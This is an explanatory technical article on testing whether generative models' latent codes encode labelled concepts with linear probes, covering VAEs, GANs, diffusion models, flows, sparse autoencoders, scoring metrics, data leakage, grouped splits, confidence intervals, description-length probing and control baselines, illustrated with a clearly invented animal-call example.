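# Testing whether a generative model's latent codes recover labelled concepts

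## What the test is and what a positive result could mean

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of photographs, recordings, protein sequences or texts how to produce new examples of the same kind. It usually represents each example internally as a vector of numbers, called the example's latent code, and each entry in the vector is a latent. Training adjusts the model only to reconstruct or generate its data well, so any meaning the latents acquire is a by-product.

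A concept is a category or quantity that people can label, such as a call type, a protein domain or a hair colour. Researchers often want to know whether a model trained without labels has learned the same concepts that experts use. In the usual test, they freeze the model, compute the latent code of every example in a labelled set, and fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the label from the code. They then score the probe on held-out labels, which nobody used to train the generative model, to choose latents or settings, or to fit the probe. If the probe predicts these labels well, the concept is linearly decodable from the code.

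In *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2024), Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues ran such probes on several image models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Probes for "male" and "heavy makeup" reached 80% accuracy on the codes of three of the models. Such a score could mean that training organised the code around the concept or, at the other extreme, merely that information about the concept survived in the code.

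The worked numbers from here on come from an invented example. A laboratory trains a model with 64 latents on a large archive of unlabelled animal calls. It then gathers 10,000 more recordings from 50 animals, and experts mark each recording as an alarm call or not. Because the example is invented, we can stipulate that exactly 1,000 of these recordings are in fact alarm calls. A real laboratory would have only the expert labels, which can be wrong or missing.

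### Where the latent code comes from

The invented laboratory uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), the family in which the code is easiest to get at. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an example into a short vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the example from that vector. In a plain autoencoder the encoder returns one point. A VAE's encoder returns a range of plausible values instead. As *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) sets it out, the encoder gives two numbers for each latent, a mean and a standard deviation, which together define a bell curve:

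q(z | x) = Normal( μ(x), σ²(x) )

Here x is the example and z is its code. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the same step as a move from one latent point to a distribution from which different codes may be drawn. In the invented example, one recording might give latent 17 a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a fairly narrow range. Training balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty for bell curves that differ from the standard one, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a latent has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every recording, it carries no information about any of them. The model uses one encoder for all examples, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains, so it can encode a recording that was not in the training data in a single pass.

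Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have no encoder. A GAN's generator turns a random vector into an image, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. The code is thus an input, and a GAN offers no "inverse model" from data back to code, as Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, put it. Anyone who holds a labelled photograph has to search for a code that would have produced it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, write the search as

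z* = argmin over z of ℓ( G(z), x )

where G is the generator and ℓ measures how far the generated image lies from the real one. One can train an encoder to guess z*, or improve z* step by step for each image, or start from the encoder's guess and refine it. Encoders are quick but sometimes lose a face's identity. Step-by-step search reconstructs better and costs much more computation.

The expert labelled x, but the probe receives the code of G(z*). If the inversion drops a pair of glasses, the probe for glasses will fail even if the GAN represents glasses neatly in its own codes. Badrinath and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new images from known codes. These images have exact codes, but no expert has labelled them.

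The test is harder still to apply to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image a little at a time and generate by starting from pure noise and repeating that step. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, argues that they have no single latent space in the older sense. Their internal activations change at every timestep and form a grid of vectors (8 by 8, for example) rather than the single vector of a VAE, and long-range "skip connections" carry part of the information around the narrowest layer. Schaerf copied one layer's activations from one image's generation into another's and found that some layers governed layout, others content, and others surface detail and colour. The positions of these layers differed from model to model.

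A researcher must therefore choose what to use as a diffusion model's latent code. A common choice is the "h-space", the activations at the narrowest layer. In the face model that *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) examines, the h-space has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 numbers at each timestep. The choice of timestep also matters. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) reports that classification accuracy peaks at an intermediate noise level, since the activations follow fine detail when there is little noise and collapse towards noise when there is a lot. Badrinath and colleagues used the noised image itself as the code, and their probes did poorly on it. They attributed this to the heavy noise, which leaves the image hardly an encoding at all.

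The alternative is to add an encoder. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) trains one alongside the diffusion model, so that each image gets a compact code and a leftover noise vector. Changing the noise vector while keeping the code fixed alters only minor details, such as the pattern of the hair. Linear classifiers predicted 40 facial attributes better from the compact code than from codes obtained by inverting StyleGAN, with average scores of 0.92 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Some of that gap may come from the inversion rather than from StyleGAN itself.

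A normalizing flow, the older kind of flow model, passes noise through a chain of invertible functions. Running the chain backwards gives an exact code for any image, but the code is as large as the image. In the comparison by Badrinath and colleagues, the flow used 12,288 latents for a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, while the VAE used 512. Flow matching, the newer kind, learns a velocity that carries noise smoothly to data. Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, observe that its standard training does not encourage the starting noise to expose meaning. They too add an encoder, which makes part of the starting point depend on the image.

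Language models, finally, produce a vector of activations at every layer for every piece of text they read. One can probe those vectors directly. Many researchers first rewrite them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-expresses each activation vector as many latents, few of them active at once. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

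f(x) = σ( W_enc x + b_enc )  and  x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

In these formulas, x is the activation vector, f(x) is the vector of SAE latents, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. There are far more latents than activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many latents active together. The hope is that each latent will then respond to one recognisable thing, but this is not part of the definition of an SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the neutral word "latents" because it has yet to be established whether they match features of the underlying model.

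### The probe and its scores

Linear probes date from 2016, when Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier to every layer of image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They mostly used these probes to predict the same classes the networks were learning, but noted that probes could test for any other factor in the same way.

For a yes-or-no concept the probe computes

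p(y = 1 | z) = sigmoid( w·z + b )

The label y is 1 if the concept is present. The vector w holds one weight per latent, w·z is the weighted sum of the latents, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts any sum t to a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. The invented laboratory's probe has 65 numbers to fit, 64 weights and the constant b, and fitting them does not change the model. As Alain and Bengio point out, the fitting problem is convex, so a fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution. For a choice among several categories, a softmax function replaces the sigmoid, and for a quantity such as pitch, the sum w·z + b is the prediction, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out.

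Suppose now that each of the 10,000 invented recordings gets a prediction from a probe fitted without it, and that the laboratory counts a probability above 0.5 as "alarm". The outcome might look like this:

| | Predicted alarm | Predicted other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm call | 800 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Other call | 450 (false positives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 9,000 |

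Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here (800 + 8,550)/10,000 = 93.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that never predicts an alarm would score 90%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on the two classes. The first probe classifies 80% of alarm calls and 95% of other calls correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 87.5%, while the probe that never predicts an alarm scores 50%. Badrinath and colleagues report 80% accuracy for "male" and "heavy makeup", which is likewise hard to interpret without the share of positive labels.

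Recall is the share of true alarm calls that the probe finds, 800/1,000 = 0.80. Precision is the share of its alarm predictions that are right, 800/1,250 = 0.64. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.71 here. It drops sharply if either is low. Precision and F1 also depend on how common the concept is. The same probe, with the same success rate on each class, would have much higher precision if half of the recordings were alarm calls.

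All of these scores depend on the cut-off of 0.5, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen alarm call a higher score than a randomly chosen other call, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calculating it requires the full list of scores, not just the table. The 0.92 and 0.89 from *Diffusion Autoencoders* are AUROCs, and *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) uses the same measure on the same kind of facial attributes to check what information the codes retain after a change to the training procedure.

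The usual score for quantities is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the average. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. R² has no lower limit on held-out data. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) saw it fall to −58.8 when they applied a probe fitted on pictures in one drawing style to pictures in another, where the numbers were on a different scale.

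### Why the probe is kept linear

It may seem odd to test for a concept with so weak an instrument, when a deep network would surely find more. The reason starts from a limit on what any code can hold. The encoder computes z from the recording x and nothing else about the call, so whatever z reveals about the concept C must have come through x. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

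I(C; z) ≤ I(C; x)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the invented example, one call in ten is an alarm, so there are about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a given call is one. If a skilled listener can always identify an alarm from the raw recording, the recording already contains all 0.47 bits of that information, and no encoder can add to it.

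The unprocessed sound file contains at least as much information about the concept as the code does, so finding the concept in the code is weak evidence that the model has achieved much. A model can, however, change how accessible that information is. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a dump of an image file's raw bytes. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would warn someone in time to escape. They also measured the difference in ResNet-50, an image classifier. A linear probe misclassified 99% of ImageNet images when given the raw pixels but only 31% when given the output of the last block of layers, although the layers in between cannot have added information about the class.

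A powerful decoder would make it hard to tell whether the latent codes already represent a concept explicitly. Given enough labelled recordings, a deep network can learn to recognise alarm calls from the raw waveform. If it also succeeded on the latent codes, that would show that they retain the information needed to identify the concept, but the decoder might have done the recognition itself. A linear probe only adds up latents with fixed weights, so it can succeed only if most of the processing has already been done. Another reason to use a linear probe is that each unit in the next layer of a typical network also begins with a weighted sum, so the probe can read roughly what that layer could extract in one step.

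Using only linear probes is a convention that not everyone accepts, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute. Hewitt and Liang warned in 2019 that a high-capacity probe may learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that whether a concept is present is a separate question from whether it is linearly decodable, and that a more expressive probe may better estimate its presence. White and colleagues then recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones. So a linear probe's failure does not show that the concept is missing. Even a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, when it has 32,768 latents and a few hundred labelled examples. This is one reason Alain and Bengio advise reducing the number of inputs.

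### Five claims that one score can suggest

Papers commonly report a high probe score and conclude that the model "represents" or "has learned" the concept. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, make the inference openly: if a linear probe separates examples of the concept from unrelated ones, they take this as evidence of learning. But "represents" covers a range. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a work on robot-control models, places at one end the claim that a correlated signal can be extracted, and at the other the claim that editing the signal steers the model. For latent codes it helps to keep five claims apart:

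1. The information is present: some decoder, however elaborate, could recover the concept from the code.
2. The concept is linearly decodable.
3. Training put it there.
4. One latent carries it.
5. The model uses it when generating.

Each claim is about a particular model, place in that model, definition of the concept and set of data, as Lee and colleagues insist for the linear case. None of the claims follows from the one above it.

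A model's codes can contain a concept that a linear probe cannot decode accurately. Lee and colleagues take an example from work by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move. The codes still contained the colour information. If a code records whose stone it is and which colour moves next, then "black" means either "mine, with black to move" or "yours, with white to move". No weighted sum can express that kind of either-or, but a small nonlinear decoder can. Sumba and colleagues found a comparable gap on ImageNet photographs, where a linear probe identified the right class 9.07% of the time and a nonlinear probe 27.96%, using the same frozen codes.

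Linear decodability does not require training the model. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio probed a network with random weights, and its early layers alone brought the probe's error down from 8% to 2%. The general reason, according to Kutluozen and colleagues, is that a wide enough random network produces so many different mixtures of its input that a weighted sum of them can match almost any smooth function. In their simulation, random networks about 100 units wide let a linear probe recover two hidden coordinates practically as well as trained ones did. In the invented example, alarm calls might simply be louder than other calls, and a random encoder would probably preserve loudness. This is why researchers run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model.

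Even if training did put the concept in the code, it may be spread across many latents. Suppose, for simplicity, that the latents are independent standard normal variables and the concept is present exactly when the sum of two of them is positive. A probe on both latents is always right, while a probe on either one is right 75% of the time. If the concept instead depends on the sum of all 64 latents, a probe on one latent is right only 54% of the time, while a probe on all of them is still perfect. A milder version of this occurs in real networks. Konz and colleagues probed image classifiers for "snake" and for a certain visual texture boundary. Probes restricted to a few units still detected the concepts to some extent, but clearly less well than probes on the whole layer.

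A latent that closely tracks a concept may still have no effect on generation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. In a diffusion model, the narrowest layer could track a concept while the picture gets the same concept through a skip connection. VAEs are somewhat less prone to this problem, because their training penalizes information that the decoder does not need. But even a VAE's decoder may use a latent for something other than the concept it tracks. The invented model's decoder might use latent 17 to set the loudness of a call, so that raising it makes the call louder without turning it into an alarm.

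To find out, researchers have to change the code and observe the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in language models: they located a decodable direction with a linear probe, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers amplified a latent instead of removing one. When they turned up an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text drifted towards the bridge.

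A model can use a concept even if no single latent carries it. A decoder that multiplies the code by a matrix of weights can draw on a sum over all 64 latents as easily as on one of them. The latents that most resemble the probe also may not be the ones that affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe direction that affects a model's behaviour, and treats it as a separate question whether the SAE latents most closely aligned with that direction carry the effect.

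## Preparing the codes, splitting the labelled data and fitting the probe

Two laboratories can probe the same frozen model for the same concept and get different scores. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list several choices that affect a probe's score: regularisation, optimiser, early stopping, the treatment of unequal class sizes and the split between training and test data. The researcher makes other choices earlier, when turning each example into a row of numbers.

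### From a recording to a row of numbers

With a VAE, the invented laboratory could give the probe the means of the latents, a random sample from their bell curves, or both the means and the standard deviations. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on the MNIST digits, using four VAEs with 32 latents each and a small neural network as the classifier. For the VAE with the widest bell curves, one random sample per digit gave 89.3% accuracy, and averaging the predictions from 100 samples gave 95.6%. The means gave 96.8%, and the means with the standard deviations gave 97.1%. For the VAE with the narrowest bell curves, all four accuracies were between 97.3% and 98.0%. The mean is the usual choice because it adds no random noise and needs only one column per latent.

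The choice of layer can matter much more. In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues fitted linear classifiers at three layers of a VAE's encoder, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. Accuracy was 53.8% at the last convolutional layer, 42.1% at the next layer and 39.6% on the final code of 64 numbers. Only the final code reaches the decoder, so a claim about the latent code has to rest on the 39.6% figure. With a diffusion model, a laboratory will want to try several timesteps too.

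Some models return a vector for every moment or position. If the invented model produced 64 numbers for each tenth of a second, a two-second recording would have 1,280 numbers and a longer one would have more. Averaging over time ("pooling") reduces every recording to 64 numbers, but it dilutes short events. If latent 17 jumps to 5 for a fifth of a second during an alarm call and otherwise stays at 0, its average over two seconds is only 0.5. Its maximum is still 5, but a stray click could also produce a high maximum. In the h-space of the face model described earlier, averaging over the 8 × 8 positions would reduce 32,768 numbers to 512 and discard information about where things are in the picture.

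The last step is to standardise each latent by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Fitting usually penalises large weights, and a latent that varies by 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one that varies by 1 to have the same effect. This matters in VAEs, which often have "passive" latents, whose means hardly vary, alongside "active" ones. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, fitted logistic regressions to VAE codes of toy photographs, adding the latents in order from the most active. With raw codes, accuracy levelled off once all the active latents were in, but with normalised codes it kept rising slightly as they added the passive ones, so the passive latents still carried a little information about the label.

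A probe can recover that information from the means but barely from random samples, because the sampling noise of a passive latent has a standard deviation near 1, which is far larger than a variation of 0.01 in the means. The decoder receives samples during training, so a probe on standardised means may recover information that the decoder could barely have used.

The averages and standard deviations should come from the training rows alone, because otherwise the test recordings influence the probe's inputs. The effect is usually slight with thousands of recordings, but avoiding it takes no extra work.

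### Three places where labels can leak in

The labels used for the final score must not be used to train the generative model, to choose latents, layers or settings, or to fit the probe.

If labels enter the training of the generative model, a high probe score may only show that the supervision worked. In the "identifiable" VAE, one of the models that Clapham and colleagues tested, the encoder computes the code from each example and extra information about it, which can be its class. A probe for the class could then just recover what the researchers had put in. Supervision can also be less direct. In *Interactive Disentanglement*, Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021) trained an image model on pairs of pictures that shared a known property, such as colour. The model wasn't given the colour, but someone had to know it to form the pairs. Stopping the training at the checkpoint with the best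 probe score also uses labels.

Choosing layers or settings by their scores on the test labels inflates the reported score, because the best result is partly luck. Suppose the laboratory tries 20 combinations of layer and pooling, that all of them would score 0.86 in the long run, and that each measured score has a random error of about 0.017. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.89. In practice, all 20 probes are tested on the same recordings and share part of their error, so the inflation is smaller.

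Picking single latents out of thousands is far riskier. With 400 recordings labelled by coin toss and 32,768 latents of pure noise, the 100 latents that best match the labels will each have a correlation of about 0.16 with them by chance. A probe using those 100 latents can match the random labels on roughly 90% of the recordings. Cross-validating the probe afterwards will not reveal the mistake, because all 400 labels were already used to choose the latents.

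A score on the recordings that the probe learned from means little. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 makes this precise. It counts how many ways of labelling n points a hyperplane (a flat boundary, which is all a linear probe can draw) is able to separate without error. For points in general position, meaning without coincidental alignments, the number in d dimensions is

2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d) ]

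where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. There are 2ⁿ labellings altogether. With d = 64, the share that a hyperplane can separate therefore equals the chance of getting at most 64 heads in n−1 coin tosses:

| Recordings | Share of all labellings that a 64-latent probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 65 | 100% |
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 130 | 50% |
| 160 | 0.9% |
| 200 | less than 0.0001% |

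The value for 130 is exactly one half, since 129 tosses are as likely to give at most 64 heads as to give 65 or more. A perfect fit on 100 training recordings is therefore no evidence that the codes encode the concept. Perfect fits to arbitrary labels soon become very unlikely as the set grows, but training accuracy still overstates how well the probe performs. With 400 recordings and coin-toss labels, a 64-latent probe gets about two thirds of its training labels right. With 32,768 latents, the 100% row of the table would extend to 32,769 recordings, over three times as many as the laboratory has labelled.

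### Splitting by animal

The laboratory has 200 recordings from each of 50 animals. If it assigns recordings to the training and test sets at random, almost every animal will appear in both. Suppose eight animals act as lookouts, and half of each lookout's recordings are alarm calls, 800 in all. The other 42 animals supply the remaining 200 alarm calls. A probe that distinguished only the animals' voices could label every recording of a lookout as an alarm call and every other recording as a non-alarm call. It would correctly classify 80% of the alarm calls and 8,200 of the 9,000 other calls, which gives a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

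The laboratory's own probe scored 87.5%. If that figure came from a split by recording, it would be hard to tell whether the probe was detecting alarm calls or individual lookouts. The voice probe's score would fall to about 50% on animals absent from its training data. So the laboratory should put all of each animal's recordings on the same side of the split.

The same goes for patients and protein families. Two scans of one patient share the same anatomy and often the same diagnosis. Proteins in one family descend from a common ancestor, so they tend to share long stretches of sequence as well as their domains. A random split mostly tests whether the probe can recognise close relatives of its training examples.

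The right unit for splitting the data depends on the claim. If a laboratory only wants to sort the calls of these 50 animals, it can split by recording, preferably with different days in the two sets. If it wants to make a claim about the species, it needs to split by animal. Even then, the probe can predict the labels from properties that many animals share, such as a noisy recording site, rather than from the concept.

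### Fitting

The probe's weights are those that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ Σ wⱼ²

The first sum runs over the training recordings and grows when the probe gives a low probability p to what turns out to be the right answer. The second runs over the latents and penalises large weights. Regularisation is the general name for such a penalty. A large λ keeps the weights small and makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training set, but too large a λ stops it from fitting the concept. With 50 animals, the laboratory can choose λ by cross-validation as follows:

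1. Set aside ten animals and leave their labels alone until the end.
2. Divide the other 40 animals into five groups of eight.
3. For each candidate λ, fit the probe on four groups and score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has had its turn. Standardise afresh each time, using only the four groups.
4. Pick the λ with the best average score and refit the probe on all 40 animals.
5. Score this probe once on the ten animals.

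The layer, the timestep and the pooling can go through step 3 in the same way.

Alarm calls make up only a tenth of the recordings, so a probe can do well on the first sum while classifying them poorly. The laboratory could discard other calls until the classes are equal, losing 8,000 of its 10,000 labels, or it could keep them all and count each alarm call nine times. Both methods raise the predicted probability of an alarm call. A probability of 0.5 from a balanced probe corresponds to about 0.1 at the natural rate of alarm calls. Subtracting log 9 ≈ 2.2 from the constant b corrects for this.

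The mix of classes in the test set also affects precision. The laboratory's probe has a precision of 0.64, but it would reach 0.94 on a test set that is half alarm calls. A paper should not report the higher figure as though it applied in the field.

Chun and colleagues propose a measure called manifold capacity, which needs no fitted probe. The capacity is 2/N*, where N* is roughly the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions onto which the codes can be projected with the two labels still separable. They applied it to language models that were solving logic problems step by step. Capacity for an intermediate answer peaked just before the model wrote that answer and then fell, while the accuracy of ordinary probes stayed high long afterwards. Computing capacity doesn't require tuning a penalty or choosing a split, but the result describes only the codes used to compute it (256 in the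 main experiment), so it cannot replace a test on new examples.

### How far to trust the score

Suppose now that there are no lookouts and that every animal has 20 alarm calls among its 200 recordings. For the final test the laboratory takes 20 alarm calls and 20 other calls from each of the ten animals it set aside, and the probe gets 344 of these 400 recordings right. Its accuracy is 0.86. If the recordings were independent, the standard error would be

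√(0.86 × 0.14 / 400) ≈ 0.017

and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.83 to 0.89.

But calls from the same animal are alike, so a probe that fails on one will often fail on another. Suppose the numbers of correct answers for the ten animals, out of 40 each, are 39, 38, 38, 37, 36, 35, 34, 32, 29 and 26. The standard deviation of the ten accuracies is 0.106. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.034, twice the first figure. The 400 recordings therefore estimate the probe's accuracy about as precisely as 107 independent ones would.

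Resampling by animal (the "cluster bootstrap") gives an interval without a formula. Each resample consists of ten animals drawn at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and it includes all 40 recordings of each animal drawn. Over several thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the accuracies here runs from about 0.79 to 0.92. With so few animals, this interval is slightly too narrow. A t-interval on the ten animals' accuracies is wider, at 0.78 to 0.94.

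Testing more animals would lower the standard error much more than making more recordings of these ten. Even 4,000 recordings from the ten would only bring it down to about 0.03, because the differences between animals would remain. To compare two layers or two models, the laboratory should score both on the same recordings and resample the difference, since a difficult animal tends to lower both scores.

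None of these intervals includes variation from the fitting. Hjelm and colleagues fitted each of their linear classifiers five times, and the results for the middle of the three VAE layers varied by ±3.7 percentage points. Since the fitting problem is convex, repeated fits should agree closely, so some of these fits may have stopped too early.

### Two published tests

Badrinath and colleagues made most of these choices explicitly when they probed for the 40 CelebA labels. For each label, they counted the photographs with and without it among the first 9,000, took the smaller count, and trained on 80% of that number from each group. For a label that applies to a tenth of the photographs, this gives 720 training examples from each group. Their probes were linear regressions with a lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and sets many to exactly zero. They tested each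 probe on 200 held-out codes, 100 with the label and 100 without.

Guessing would score 50%, so the 80% accuracy for "male" and "heavy makeup" is well above chance. With 200 independent codes, the standard error of that accuracy is 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%. Differences of a few points between labels or models could easily be due to chance, and the highest score among 40 labels will slightly overstate that label's true accuracy.

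Comparisons between the models are less reliable. Badrinath and colleagues set the lasso penalty at 0.005 for the two autoencoders, 0.02 for the diffusion model and 0.1 for the flow, but do not explain how they chose these values. The flow needed a penalty because it has more latents than any probe had training examples. They also do not mention splitting the data by person. CelebA has several photographs of many celebrities, and the "male" label rarely changes between photographs of the same person, so a probe might score higher by recognising faces.

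They also probed the flow during training. By the sixth of 26 passes through the data, accuracy had begun to level off for every label they tracked, and for "smiling" and the labels related to gender it changed little after the first pass. Much of a score that levels off this early may come from the model's architecture, and only a comparison with an untrained flow can show whether it does.

The second test uses CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. Sumba and colleagues compared the codes of several models under a linear probe and a small neural network:

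| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| BiGAN (a GAN trained together with an encoder) | 44.9% | 52.5% |
| Deep InfoMax (an encoder without a generator) | 49.6% | 69.1% |
| Structured flow matching (their own model) | 50.3% | 66.6% |

Only the last row is new. Sumba and colleagues took the other figures from Zhang and colleagues, who had taken them from Hjelm and colleagues. In the original experiment, the linear probe was a support vector machine, which fits the flat boundary with the widest margin. The nonlinear probe had one hidden layer of 200 units. Hjelm and colleagues averaged the nonlinear classifiers over the last 100 rounds of training rather than picking the best round, which could have scored well by luck. For their own row, Sumba and colleagues list the data used for model selection as "not specified", so readers cannot check whether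 the test labels influenced any settings.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the standard error of each score is about half a percentage point. The VAE's gap of 15 points is therefore too large to be explained by sampling error in the test set. It indicates that the 64 numbers hold information about the class that the linear probe did not extract.

Hjelm and colleagues print exactly the same linear score, 39.59 ± 0.01, for another model whose nonlinear score is only 31.2%, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. That puts the exact size of the first gap in doubt, but Zhang and colleagues also trained their own VAE with 64 latents, and it scored 46.8% with a linear probe and 57.9% with a nonlinear one, a gap of 11 points. The two results also show that a VAE's score depends a lot on which VAE is tested.

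The nonlinear probe could have learned the classes itself from its 50,000 labelled pictures, so the gap does not show that the VAE had already learned them and encoded them nonlinearly. In the figures that Zhang and colleagues collected, a linear probe scores 35.3% on raw pixels, only about four points lower than on the VAE's code, so by this measure the encoder made the classes only slightly more accessible.

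The gap between the linear and nonlinear scores also does not measure how much information a code contains. Zhang and colleagues gave some of their VAEs a decoder that predicts each pixel partly from its neighbours, so the code no longer had to carry fine detail. On MNIST this lowered the nonlinear score from 97.9% to 96.9% but raised the linear score from 90.9% to 95.2%. The code held less information in total, but a linear probe could use more of it. On CIFAR-10 the most powerful decoder of this kind raised both scores, the linear to 71.1% and the nonlinear to 75.3%.

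### How many labels the probe needs

A single score also doesn't show how much labelled data the probe needed to reach it, so the laboratory plots a learning curve. It fits the probe on 2, 5, 10, 20 and then 40 animals and scores each fit on the same held-out animals. If the curve is flat after five animals, the concept is easy to find in the code. If it is still climbing at 40, the final score depends partly on how many animals the laboratory labelled.

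Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn the curve into one number. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the codes, while only Alice has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted at 0.5 costs 1 bit and one predicted at 0.9 costs 0.15. In the "online" version, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any probe. Both then fit the same probe to those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block. They refit on everything sent so far and carry on. With K classes and S − 1 further blocks, the total is

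L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ( labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ ),  i = 1, …, S − 1

where pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov let the blocks grow from 0.1% of the data to all of it, roughly doubling each time.

In the invented example there are 8,000 labels from the 40 training animals. Each block should consist of whole animals, since otherwise the probe would get to know an animal in one block and meet it again in the next. Suppose the laboratory compares two models, A and B:

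| Labels sent | Labels the probe was fitted on | Model A, bits per label | Model B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4,001–8,000 | 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 2,070 bits | 2,410 bits |

With plenty of labels, the two models perform equally well. Model B's total is 340 bits longer because its probes needed more examples to reach that performance.

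Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model, by probing its layers for each word's part of speech. The first and second layers above the word embeddings gave almost the same accuracy, 97.5% and 97.3%, and the second layer scored higher with a different random seed for the probe. The description lengths were 96,000 and 115,000 bits, and the first layer's was clearly shorter with all five seeds. They also aimed to expose probes that merely memorise random labels, which are a standard control.

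They also used a second, "variational" version, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Alice sends the weights first, with only as much precision as needed, and then the labels. This gave 85,000 and 103,000 bits, with the layers in the same order. The variational version requires a special kind of probe, while the online version only needs an ordinary probe fitted several times. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same two ways of computing the length for its own probes.

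Description lengths can only be compared on the same labels, so Voita and Titov also report compression, which is the length without any learning divided by the length with the probe. This ratio is misleadingly high for rare concepts. At 1 bit per label, the laboratory's labels would take 8,000 bits, and model A would seem to compress them 3.9 times. But a code that uses only the fact that a tenth of the calls are alarms needs about 3,750 bits, and relative to that baseline model A compresses the labels only 1.8 times.

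## Checking the score against untrained models and other controls

An accuracy, like a compression ratio, means little until one compares it with what a cruder method achieves. The invented laboratory's probe scored 0.86 on 400 recordings from ten held-out animals, half of them alarm calls. Suppose the laboratory also runs five controls on the same recordings:

| Input and labels | Accuracy | Explanation under test |
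|---|---|---|
| No input, always the same answer | 0.50 | Class sizes alone produce the score |
| Trained encoder's code, shuffled labels | 0.50 | Luck or a leak produces it |
| 64 principal components of the sound | 0.70 | The concept was already easy to read from the input |
| Untrained encoder's code | 0.76 | The architecture produces it without training |
| **Trained encoder's code** | **0.86** | |
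| Network trained on the alarm labels | 0.93 | (Ceiling for the comparison) |

The probe scores 36 points above guessing but only 10 points above the result for the untrained encoder. Only the second difference helps show whether training put the concept in the code.

### Guessing, shuffled labels and noise

The score for guessing has to be measured on the same test set as the probe's score, so here it is 50%, not the 90% it would be on all 10,000 recordings.

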